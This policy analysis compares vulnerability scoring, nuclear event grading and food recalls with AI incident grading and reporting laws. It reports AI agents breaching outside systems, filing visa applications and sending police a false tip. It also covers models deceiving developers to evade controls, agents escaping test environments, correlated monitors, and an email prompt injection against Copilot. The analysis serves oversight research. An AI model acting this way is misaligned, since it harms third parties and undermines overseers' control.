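The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program, which began in 1999, gives each publicly known vulnerability an identifier made up of the letters CVE, a year and a serial number. MITRE, a nonprofit, runs the program for CISA, but software makers, security firms and government agencies assign most of the identifiers as "numbering authorities". *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program* puts the number of these authorities at 453 in 2025.

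A numbering authority has to decide what counts as one vulnerability. Broadly, two faults get separate numbers if engineers can fix them independently. If ten products contain the same faulty shared code, one number covers all ten. The authority then publishes a record that describes the fault and lists the affected products and versions.

Tom Alrich, who works on a standard for naming commercial software, complains in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) that a large and growing share of new CVE records have no machine-readable product identifier. Without one, a company's scanner cannot match the vulnerability to the computers that have it.

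### The arithmetic of a severity score

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) turns a description of a vulnerability into a number from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains it. In version 3.1, which is still widely used, the scorer answers eight questions, and most answers have a numerical weight.

For example, the home router from the previous section lets anyone on the internet change its settings. Four questions are about how easy the attack is. The attacker can reach the router over the internet (0.85), needs no special conditions (0.77), needs no password (0.85), and does not need the owner to click on anything (0.85).

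Ease of attack = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

Three more questions are about the damage. Suppose the attacker cannot read the household's data (0) but can alter the router completely (0.56) and cut off the connection (0.56).

Damage = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56)] = 5.18

The scorer must also decide whether the damage spreads to systems that a different authority controls, which would change the formula. Here the scorer decides it doesn't, adds the two results to get 9.07 and rounds up to 9.1, which is "critical". If an attacker had to be on the home's wifi to reach the flaw, the first weight would fall to 0.62 and the score to 8.1, or "high". If the scorer decided that controlling the router also meant reading the household's data, the score would be 9.8.

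The numbering authority often supplies a severity score along with the record, and others base rules on that score. For example, companies that take card payments generally fail a compulsory external scan if it finds a vulnerability that scores 4.0 or more.

FIRST's user guide warns that CVSS measures severity, not risk. Unless someone adds optional adjustments, the score doesn't reflect whether attackers are using the vulnerability or whether the affected device is in, say, a hospital. CISA therefore keeps a separate list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use. *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) describes four that CISA added on November 20, 2026. Three scored 9.8 and one scored 6.5, but federal agencies had to deal with all four by November 23. An agency that patched strictly in order of score would have left the 6.5 until after every "high" and "critical" vulnerability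 on its network.

Researchers at CERT/CC, the disclosure coordinator, raised a more basic objection in a 2018 paper, *Towards Improving CVSS*. The answers to CVSS's questions are rankings, such as none, low and high, and the researchers saw no good justification for multiplying them as if they were measurements. Version 4.0, from 2023, still measures severity, but it replaces the multiplication with a table based on experts' comparisons of different combinations of answers.

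### One contract and a growing backlog

On April 15, 2025, MITRE confirmed that its federal funding to run the CVE program would lapse the next day. Former CISA director Jen Easterly compared a shutdown to all the world's libraries losing their card catalogs on the same day, eSecurity Planet reported. CISA extended the contract late that night, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). The contract was worth $57.8 million and the extension lasted 11 months, according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*.

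Hartman, then a senior CISA official, denied that money had been short and blamed a "contract administration issue". That is hardly more reassuring, since a paperwork problem at one agency could then endanger names that security teams use worldwide. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* reports that the US government has always been the program's only funder, and recommends that other countries share the cost and the control. The European Union has its own vulnerability database, but it too is based on CVE numbers.

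The program's funding now looks safer. CISA and MITRE renegotiated the contract, and *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (CSO Online, 2026) cited sources who said the program had become a protected line in CISA's budget. The contract's terms are secret even from the program's board, and MITRE has refused one member's repeated requests to see them. In June 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a plan to write the agency's role into law through the annual defense bill. By August, officials were warning Congress against rules that would make the program harder to adapt, according to *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

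Volume is the harder problem to solve. For years NIST tried to add a severity score and a product list to every CVE record in its National Vulnerability Database. A backlog began to build in early 2024. In 2025 the staff processed nearly 42,000 records, 45 percent more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind because submissions had grown by 263 percent since 2020. The NIST computer scientist Harold Booth told a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there," according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

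In April 2026 NIST (2026) stopped trying to process every vulnerability. It now gives priority to those that are on CISA's list or that affect software the federal government uses or software classed as critical, as SC Media reported. The rest, including the old backlog, have no scheduled date, though anyone can request one by email. NIST also stopped routinely scoring vulnerabilities that a numbering authority has already scored. Many numbering authorities are software makers, so the only score for a vulnerability now often comes from the maker of the affected product.

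The number of new CVE records has kept rising. CISA counted more than 67,000 for the year by mid-September. One forecast put the total at 96,000 by the end of December (O'Flaherty, 2026, *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*), but it had passed 100,000 by November 18 (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). AI-assisted searches account for part of the rise.

### The nuclear event scale

Nuclear regulators see so few serious events that they can consider each one individually. They rate events on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the nuclear agency of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) introduced in 1990. The scale runs from 0, for a deviation with no safety significance, to 7, for a major accident. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Each level is meant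 to be about ten times as severe as the one below it.

Raters grade an event on three criteria and keep the highest grade. They consider harm to people and the environment, damage to radiation barriers inside the plant, and "defense in depth", the layers of protection that should stop one failure from becoming an accident. For large releases, they convert the radioactive material into an equivalent amount of iodine-131. A converted total in the thousands of terabecquerels, a unit of radioactivity, indicates level 6, and one above several tens of thousands indicates level 7.

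The defense-in-depth test lets raters grade an event that harmed nobody. They ask how bad the outcome could have been if every safeguard had failed, and how many safeguards were still working. An event can reach level 3 on this test alone. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor vessel's steel lid. No radiation escaped, and the US regulator rated the event level 3.

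The country where a nuclear event happens assigns its severity grade and can revise it. Japan provisionally rated Fukushima level 4 on March 12, 2011, level 5 six days later and level 7 on April 12. The scale is also crude at the top. Fukushima and Chernobyl are both rated level 7, the highest level, although estimates at the time put Fukushima's radioactive release at roughly a tenth of Chernobyl's.

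An INES grade triggers few actions, though the IAEA asks countries to notify it of events at level 2 and above. The grade helps the public and foreign governments understand what happened. American plant staff use a separate set of four emergency classes to decide within minutes whether to call out emergency teams.

### Recall classes

American food regulators use only three grades of severity for recalls. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts a recall in class I if the product has a reasonable probability of causing serious illness or death, as soft cheese contaminated with listeria does. Class II covers products that may cause temporary or reversible illness, or that have only a remote chance of causing serious harm. Class III covers products that are unlikely to harm anyone, such as packaged food sold without an English label. The Agriculture Department, which handles meat and poultry,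 uses nearly the same classes.

A panel of FDA scientists considers whether anyone has fallen ill, how serious and likely the harm is, and whether children or other vulnerable people eat the product. The company has usually begun the recall by then. The recall's severity class influences how prominently the agency warns the public and how thoroughly someone checks that shops received the notice.

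Unlike CVSS, the recall classes include likelihood, so they are much closer to a measure of risk. They are still coarse, since class II covers both a probable stomach ache and a small chance of death.

| | CVSS score | INES level | Recall class |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it grades | A weakness, whether or not anyone has used it | An event that has happened | A product in circulation |
| What goes in | Ease of attack and technical damage | Harm, damaged barriers, failed safeguards | Seriousness and likelihood of illness |
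| Who assigns it | Often the software's own maker | The country where the event happened | A government agency |
| What it sets in motion | Patching order, some contractual rules | Public and international notice | Public warnings, depth of checks |

### What exists for AI

The best known of the many lists of AI problems is the AI Incident Database, which began as a spreadsheet in 2018. Anyone can submit a report, often a news article, and editors group reports about the same event under one incident number. The database held 6,173 reports by May 2026 (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, talk at NIST's workshop). Incident 6 is Microsoft's chatbot Tay posting racist messages on Twitter. The number identifies what happened and would be the same even if nobody knew which fault in Tay allowed it.

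The database's founders had trouble settling on the word "incident". McGregor recalls that "accidents" and "failures" left out deliberate harm, while "vulnerabilities" and "hazards" did not refer to events. He counts about seven organizations that track AI incidents, and dozens that track data breaches, online abuse, faulty consumer products and other harms in which AI may play a part. He expects many databases to continue and wants them to share data.

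The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) lists 29 items a report can cover, from the type of harm to the details of the AI system, so that countries with different laws can still compare cases. The OECD's definitions also provide a rough scale of severity. A hazard could plausibly lead to harm, and an incident has led to harm. A serious incident involves, for example, a death or major damage to critical infrastructure, and a disaster is serious enough to strain a community's ability to cope.

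At the same workshop, Thompson's *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management* presented a finer scale that researchers at MIT use. The researchers adapted it from two earlier scales and had more than 270 experts use it to judge how bad various AI risks could become by 2030.

| Grade | Physical harm | Financial loss | Intangible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | Minimal |
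| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Limited or reversible |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread or lasting |
| 4 Severe | Large-scale loss of life, under 1 million deaths | $100 million to $100 billion | Systemic or irreversible |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | Over $100 billion | Civilizational |

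The wide bands suit forecasts, where nobody can tell 300 deaths from 3,000 in advance. They would be awkward for grading events, because an accident that killed a hundred people would get the same grade as one that killed half a million. The scale also has nothing like defense in depth, so if an AI agent escaped its test environment and somebody happened to notice before it did any damage, the event would be graded "negligible".

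US agencies changed their categories within a few months. In May, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed separating attacks on AI systems from incidents in which an AI system's misuse or malfunction caused harm. The harmless escape fits neither category, but it does fit the definition of a control incident that NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October, which applies even if no one outside the company is affected.

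The October guidance leaves companies to devise their own severity scores for now, and mentions only factors such as what the agent did and how far it affected internal or external systems. Some of the guidance's practices may apply only to incidents of a certain severity. Until the agencies define that severity, each company decides for itself when those practices apply, and two companies may grade the same incident differently.

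CVE numbers identify flaws rather than events, and some flaws in AI systems already have them. In June 2025 Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711 for a flaw in its Copilot assistant and scored it 9.3 out of 10 for severity. An outsider could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant leak the recipient's data. The CVE system worked for this flaw because the attack crossed a clear security boundary in a particular product, and Microsoft could fix it.

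Other faults in models have no equally established register. The AI Vulnerability Database, a volunteer project, assigns its own numbers to ways AI systems fail, including biased or unsafe outputs. A 2024 Senate bill, the Secure AI Act, would have required NIST and CISA to extend their vulnerability databases to AI and set up a public database of AI incidents, but it lapsed without a vote.

### What a number would name

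In the invented case from the previous section, five developers' models revealed customers' addresses at different rates. Under CVE's rule these are five flaws, because each developer has to make its own fix. But the researcher found them all with one test, and anyone warned about one model would want to know about the other four. If Alder retrains its model in the autumn and the leak returns in a slightly different form, nobody can look at a line of code to decide whether it is the old flaw or a sixth.

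Jailbreaks make faults even harder to count. Testers have found many universal jailbreaks in some models, and giving each its own number would fill a catalog with variations on one weakness. But a single entry for "this model can be jailbroken" might stay open for as long as the model is in use.

Software security lists individual vulnerabilities in one catalog and types of weakness in another, the Common Weakness Enumeration. AI probably needs the same division. Each type of behavior, such as revealing confidential files to whoever asks, would have one name, with a separate record for each model. The record would give the model's version, the date, the instructions and tools the model had, and the number of failures in a stated number of attempts. Developers of hosted models would have to give every change a public version label, since otherwise a model could change under the same name and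 its record would no longer describe it.

Scoring is harder because CVSS 3.1 doesn't measure how often an attack works. Alder's model leaked in 62 of 200 attempts before the company added a filter and in 4 of 200 afterwards. If the scorer treats the original leak as an easy attack that exposes serious private data, the score is 7.5. After the filter, the score falls to 5.9 if the scorer decides the model is now difficult to attack, and otherwise stays at 7.5.

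The leak rate alone would mislead too, because an attacker can try again. At 31 percent, ten attempts have about a 98 percent chance of producing at least one leak. At 2 percent, ten attempts have an 18 percent chance, but a hundred attempts have an 87 percent chance. A useful score would need to assume some number of attempts, and the right number depends on whether the developer notices and blocks people who keep asking.

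A fault's severity also depends on the model's tools and users. A model that sometimes invents facts is more dangerous in an agent that can pay invoices than in a recipe app. CVSS lets each customer adjust a score for its own circumstances, but it is designed for faults that are the same everywhere. With a model, the instructions and tools can determine whether the fault appears at all. OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, has published an early scoring system for AI agents that combines a CVSS score with ratings for traits such as autonomy and access to tools. This helps when an agent's setup is known, but a developer that sells one model to thousands of businesses does not know most of their setups.

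Grading events avoids much of this difficulty. After an incident, a rater can look up the model version, instructions, tools and user, at least if the company kept its logs. INES is therefore a better starting point than CVSS for control incidents, and its defense-in-depth test is the part most worth copying. A rater could ask what the agent could have done if nothing had stopped it, and how many safeguards were left when it stopped. An agent that got out of its test environment but was stopped by a blocked network connection would rate lower than one that reached the open internet and stopped on its own.

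The test depends on counting only safeguards that fail independently. Nuclear engineers can check that two cooling pumps have separate power supplies. AI companies often use one model to monitor another, and if the two had similar training, the monitor may miss the other model's mistakes. A rater who counted that monitor as a full safeguard would grade the event's severity too low.

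## Legal duties to report events to a regulator

Nobody outside a company can grade an event that the company does not disclose. Governments therefore require nuclear operators and food producers to report certain events by a deadline, and the EU has required the same of makers of digital products since September 2026. Several AI laws now place a similar duty on frontier developers. But when AI agents broke into other organizations' systems in 2026, the developers mostly had no clear duty to tell anyone.

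### A phone call, then a written report

American reactor operators report a significant event twice, first by telephone and later in writing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires the call because it may have to act immediately to protect the public, or may need accurate facts to respond to public concern. The Code of Federal Regulations sets the deadlines for the call in *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* (10 CFR 50.72).

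| Deadline for the call | Main triggers |
|---|---|
| One hour | Staff declare one of the four emergency classes, or depart from the operating limits in the plant's license because an emergency requires it |
| Four hours | Staff begin a shutdown that the license requires; the protection system shuts down a running reactor; emergency cooling water enters the reactor's coolant, or should have; the operator plans a news release or notifies another agency about a health, safety or environmental matter |
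| Eight hours | The plant or one of its main safety barriers is seriously degraded; the plant is in a condition that nobody has analyzed and that significantly reduces safety; certain safety systems start in response to a genuine signal; a fault could have prevented the plant from shutting down, removing heat or containing radioactive material; a contaminated person needs treatment at an outside hospital; the plant loses much of its ability to assess an emergency or communicate about it |

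Most of these triggers involve no injury and no leak. If a storm cuts the power and an emergency generator starts as it should, the operator still has to call the regulator, because the plant depended on a safeguard. The rule also excludes minor faults. When one pump fails, the operator need not report a lost safety function if another pump in the same system was ready to do its work.

The operator must report an event even if it doesn't yet understand it. While the event lasts, the operator must also report any worsening, the results of its assessments and "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". If it discovers an event late, it must still report it if the event happened within the previous three years.

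The written account, called a licensee event report, is due within 60 days of discovery. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensee event report system* (10 CFR 50.73) requires a description that an engineer who knows nuclear plants, but not this one, can follow. The operator must describe the plant's condition before the event, what equipment was already out of service, and what happened and when. For each failure or human error, the operator must explain how staff discovered the problem and, if known, what caused it. The report must also give the manufacturer and model number of every failed component, which helps other plants that use the same part.

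The report then assesses how serious the event was, including which other equipment could have done the failed equipment's job. It describes planned repairs and changes, refers to similar past events at the plant, and names someone the NRC can call with questions.

Suppose a faulty valve makes the protection system shut down a running reactor at 2:10 a.m. on March 1. The operator has until 6:10 a.m. to call the regulator and until April 30 to send the written report. If its engineers then find the same defect in a separate cooling system, that may be reportable in its own right, because the written-report rule covers a single cause that could have disabled safety equipment in more than one system, even if nothing else went wrong.

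### Food and digital products

Since 2009, companies that make, process, pack or store food for the American market have had to report to the FDA's Reportable Food Registry within 24 hours of determining that a food is dangerous enough for a class I recall, even if nobody has fallen ill. A company is exempt if the problem began in its own plant, it caught the problem before shipping any of the food, and it corrected or destroyed the food. Infant formula and dietary supplements have separate rules. So do meat and poultry, whose producers have 24 hours to tell the Agriculture Department that adulterated or misbranded products have entered commerce.

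Buyers have to report too. In early 2010 a customer of Basic Food Flavors, a Nevada company, reported salmonella in a flavoring that many food manufacturers used. Companies recalled more than 150 products that contained it, and the FDA knew of no illnesses. The agency can require a company that reports a food to warn its supplier and its customers. To make reporting less risky, the law lets the company include a statement that its report is not an admission that the food harmed anyone.

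The EU's Cyber Resilience Act introduced reporting duties for digital products on September 11, 2026, though most of its other requirements start in December 2027. A manufacturer must report when it learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security. An early warning is due within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available, and the final report on an incident is due within a month of the 72-hour notice.

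Manufacturers send these reports through one platform to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency. They must also inform affected users. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Filing a report doesn't in itself increase the manufacturer's liability.

This law would cover some AI events, such as attackers exploiting a vulnerability in an AI app that people install. It fits control incidents badly because it covers the security of the manufacturer's own product, not what the product does to others. If an AI agent exploited a vulnerability in someone's software, the maker of that software might have to report it. But the law's definition of exploitation refers to a "malicious actor", and it is unclear whether an agent that nobody instructed is one.

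### The AI rules

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, or after loss of control of a model; catastrophic harm; a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | Up to $1 million per violation |
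| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours | New office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours | State authorities | Civil penalties |
| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
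| EU code of practice, a voluntary way to comply with the Act | The Act's triggers, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | EU AI Office | None of its own; the Act's fines apply |

SB 53 defines catastrophic harm as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) calls the law's definition of a reportable incident narrow and concludes that no AI breakout so far has clearly met it. New York and Illinois will shorten the reporting deadline without widening that definition much, so their laws would mostly make companies report faster in cases that have not yet occurred.

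One of California's reporting triggers doesn't depend on injury. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, which resembles the nuclear duty to report a degraded barrier. California's duty applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The second condition leaves developers to judge, before any catastrophe has happened, whether the deception shows that the risk has materially increased.

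The EU code's reports come in stages, like those on nuclear events and exploited vulnerabilities. After the initial report, the developer updates the AI Office at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The only deadline for companies that have not signed the code is "without undue delay".

### The White House's demand

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts, according to Fischer and Presta. In October 2026, without such a law, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials, told AI companies to report and immediately remedy any rogue behavior by their products. Visa applications by an Anthropic model, described below, prompted the directive. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described it as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the companies.

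Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes the task force's leaders warning that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". They did not specify a deadline in hours or a reporting form. At its first official meeting on October 15, the task force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It did not discuss any new laws or rules, but it put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for labs to notify the government of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems.

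The next day NIST, NSA and CISA published their voluntary practices for control incidents, which include channels for sharing reports with the three agencies. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the two efforts differ in scope. The task force's process covers many kinds of incidents, including attacks by people, while the agencies' guidance covers only control incidents.

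The process was still in preparation when the task force met on November 12. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents. As late as November 30, Fischer and Presta wrote that companies decide for themselves how, when and what to report. A company that reported nothing in early December would have defied the White House, but it probably would not have broken any federal reporting rule.

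### The 2026 incidents as a test

Five episodes show how this worked in practice.

| Event | When it happened | Who learned of it, and when | Was there a duty to report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | Summer 2026 | OpenAI notified the EU AI Office and published a technical report | California: no, officials said. EU: disputed |
| An OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June 2026 | OpenAI told the Australian government a month after discovering the breach | None clear in the US; EU doubtful |
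| Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's test | 2026 | Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked | None clear in the US; EU doubtful |
| An Anthropic model under test filed 20 incomplete US visa applications | May and August 2026 | Anthropic told the government and disclosed the episode publicly in October | None clear |
| An Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide | July 2026 | Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October | None clear |

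According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did report the breach in Europe, and outside investigators later examined it with the company's consent. The AI Office still judged the company's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

The EU case may depend on whether OpenAI had to report the breach at all. Fischer and Presta note that the breach killed or injured nobody, did not disrupt critical infrastructure, did not infringe a fundamental right and did no serious harm to property, so it arguably falls outside the Act's definition of a serious incident. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that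 regulators should interpret the duty in light of its purpose, because similar incidents might otherwise go unreported. That is a sensible reading of a law meant to give regulators early knowledge of serious risks, but it is a weak basis for a fine, because companies can fairly expect to be penalized only under wording they could have read beforehand.

In Australia, OpenAI knew about the breach for a month before it wrote to a general public inbox. The company has since apologized and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its internal investigation. Nuclear operators avoid this problem because they call within hours with whatever they know, and have 60 days to explain it in a written report. An AI company with only one deadline has a reason to wait until its account is complete, particularly if lawyers will read it.

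The Philadelphia case went wrong before reporting was possible, because Anthropic took about two months to notice the false tip. The police heard soon afterwards. California's 15-day deadline starts at discovery, so Anthropic could have met it even if the law had covered the event. For the police, most of the damage came from the two months when nobody knew the tip was false. The four-hour and most of the eight-hour nuclear deadlines run from the event, which is reasonable when instruments alert the control room within seconds. AI developers don't have equally dependable alarms, so under the same rule they would be punished for not reporting events they could not see. Starting the deadline at discovery avoids this but gives them little reason to look for events.

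Measures other than a reporting deadline can address this. A law could require developers to monitor agents that have internet access and to keep the records needed to reconstruct what they did. GovAI recommends that regulators specify which data developers must preserve, and that they require more reliable ways to establish which agent did something. The written report could also state how long the event went unnoticed and who found it. Constantin writes that AI companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. If outsiders were repeatedly the first to find the events a company reported, a regulator would know that the company's monitoring was poor.

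The organizations whose systems the agents had entered had the most urgent need to know, but California's law and the EU AI Act direct reports to public authorities and don't require developers to notify the organizations their agents attacked. Other laws, such as those on personal data, may require this, but most of the reported attacks exposed no personal data. In nuclear safety, food safety and software, notice can go beyond the regulator. Nuclear operators notify state or local authorities before they call the NRC, the FDA can make a food company warn its customers, and the Cyber Resilience Act requires notice to users.

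Reporting is harder across borders. An Australian agency has no role in California's reporting system. The EU's AI Act does let its regulators share what they learn with American counterparts, as LawAI notes, but this helps only if the EU regulators receive a report in the first place.

### A failed safeguard or a serious injury

A nuclear operator must notify its regulator when a safety system is degraded. Most AI reporting duties apply only after somebody is hurt or something important breaks. The thresholds for food and software fall between these two. A food company must report when a product is likely to make people seriously ill, and a software maker must report when attackers have started exploiting a vulnerability.

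Waiting for harm makes some sense when the regulator's job is to compensate victims or punish the company. It makes less sense when the goal is to learn, because regulators can often learn the most from cases where a safeguard failed and luck prevented the damage. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that California's SB 53 aims to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. If none of the year's breakouts clearly met the law's definition, its incident reports will contribute very little of that evidence, and regulators will have learned more from newspapers and voluntary disclosures.

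A nuclear-style rule for AI would list safeguards and require the developer to call the regulator when one fails. The list might include the barrier between a test environment and the internet, the system that monitors agents, the controls on who can copy a model's weights, and the ability to stop an agent. A rough equivalent of the nuclear trigger for an "unanalyzed condition" would be an agent doing something dangerous that the developer's safety assessment did not cover. Such a rule would probably have covered all five episodes in the table, because in each one a model acted on a real system outside its assigned task.

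GovAI recommends compulsory reports of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. Covering those stages matters because companies were still testing the models in several of the 2026 cases, whereas the EU's duties apply to developers that have put a model on the European market. A Republican member of Congress has proposed an AI Incident Reporting Act. According to AllMind's *US lawmaker introduces bill to require AI companies to report critical incidents*, developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents, including a model's attempts to evade human oversight or bypass safeguards. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, also suggests that Congress could create a reporting system, although he attributes the recent failures to ordinary engineering lapses.

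The best argument for harm-based triggers is that people can recognize harm, such as an injury, without first agreeing on what normal looks like. A trigger such as "seriously degraded" requires that agreement. Nuclear plants have it because each plant's license sets out which safety equipment must work, within what limits, and what staff must do if it doesn't. No regulator gives AI developers such a document. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their own safety frameworks, and a law could make departures from these frameworks reportable, but a company with a vague framework would then have little to report. The voluntary practices from NIST, NSA and CISA might eventually supply a common list.

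Definitions also take a long time to settle. A 2022 US law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours, once CISA has written the detailed rules. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted that the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. The institute was commenting on a proposed framework for frontier AI, and saw the same problem in the framework's term "critical safety incident". This suggests that regulators should not wait for a perfect definition before asking for any reports. A short list of obvious cases, such as an agent gaining access to another organization's computers without permission, could take effect much sooner.

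### Over-reporting, cost and legal risk

Broad reporting requirements can overwhelm a regulator. In September 2018, a few months after the EU's data protection law introduced a 72-hour duty to report breaches, Britain's data regulator was getting about 500 calls a week on its breach line. In roughly a third of them, the caller and the regulator's staff concluded that the breach did not need to be reported. Companies that fear a fine for not reporting will report almost anything, and someone has to review those reports. *Trust but Verify* lists how to triage incident information among the choices California still has to make.

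The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has reduced its own requirements for this reason. *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) cut back reports on events with little or no safety significance and gave operators 60 days instead of 30 to submit the written report. The industry later petitioned to end the non-emergency calls altogether. Of the 16 comments the commission received on the petition, 11 supported it, all from reactor operators and their trade group, and two opposed it.

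The agency's staff then drafted a proposal to end some of the calls. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated that this would save it and the industry money without affecting its ability to protect the public, though some local governments would face costs. The one-, four- and eight-hour calls were still in the regulations in July 2026. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), a list of pending rules from September, includes none specifically about event notification, although several broader ones deal with safety oversight. The separate Code of Federal Regulations rules for newer reactor designs, which the NRC completed in March 2026, use the same three deadlines.

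The petition is weaker evidence against AI reporting than it seems. NRC inspectors work at every American nuclear plant, and the industry could argue that these inspectors hear about most events even without a report. AI companies have no resident inspectors, so a regulator may not learn of an event unless the company reports it.

The calls also take little time. PolicyRisk's *NRC Renews Nuclear Event Reporting Forms, Business as Usual* (2026) summarizes a federal notice that estimates the burden at 281.5 hours a year for 563 event notifications, or half an hour each. The estimate covers other nuclear facilities as well as power plants, and it includes time spent on the form but not on the investigation behind it. A responsible AI company would have to investigate an agent's break-in even if no law required it, though writing up the findings to a regulator's standard would add real work.

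Volume is a bigger problem for AI than the cost of each report. Suppose a developer's agents carry out 2 million tasks a day, and an agent tries to go beyond its limits in one task out of 100,000. That makes 20 attempts a day, or 7,300 a year from one company, about 13 times as many notifications as the NRC receives through its forms from all the facilities they cover. If the developer applied the nuclear exception, it would leave out attempts where a second, independent safeguard was working. If that removed 99 percent of them, 73 would remain, few enough for a regulator to read. The developer could report the other attempts as a monthly count, so the regulator would still see a sudden rise.

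As with severity grades, a company counting its own safeguards has a reason to count too many as independent. A regulator could check by requesting the full records for a random sample of the attempts the company did not report.

Wide triggers could also discourage testing. Developers deliberately provoke models to misbehave, and some might do this less if they had to file a federal report for every bad result. California avoids this by excluding deception in tests designed to elicit it. A broader law could similarly exempt anything that stayed inside the test environment and left its barriers intact. The Hugging Face breach and the visa applications would still have to be reported, because they affected systems outside the test.

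A company's lawyers may worry more about what happens to the report afterwards. Hoefer observes that a candid account of what failed, and of what engineers knew at the time, is valuable to anyone trying to prevent the next incident, but could be just as valuable to a plaintiff or a prosecutor. Companies have had another reason to consider this risk since December 3, when the Department of Justice (2026) issued guidance for prosecutors who evaluate compliance programs at companies that develop or use AI. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, reports that the department expects companies to detect problems quickly and fix them, but does not intend to act as a "general regulator" of AI.

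GovAI proposes that governments pilot safe harbors to encourage early, candid reports. The Super Intelligence Force has also considered legal protection, but accounts differ on who would get it. Constantin, relaying Reuters, writes that participants at the November meeting discussed protecting operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy firms, when they report vulnerabilities and attacks. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software vendor's site, describes a recommendation that agencies limit liability for 12 months for AI companies that report. Reuters is the more reliable source. An older protection, the 2015 law that shields companies when they share information about cyber threats, expires in December 2026.

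A safe harbor for AI reports could be quite narrow. The food registry lets a company deny that its report is an admission, and the Cyber Resilience Act prevents reporting from increasing liability, but neither excuses the underlying fault. A similar clause in an AI law would stop plaintiffs from using the report itself as proof of negligence but let them prove negligence with other evidence. It should protect only companies that report on time. Otherwise a developer could stay silent for months, report only after a journalist inquired, and still claim protection.

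## Learning from near misses

A candid report prevents an accident only if it reaches people who can act on it. Before the accident at Three Mile Island, operators at another American plant had faced nearly the same emergency and resolved it, but the operators at Three Mile Island never heard about it.

### The warning from Davis-Besse

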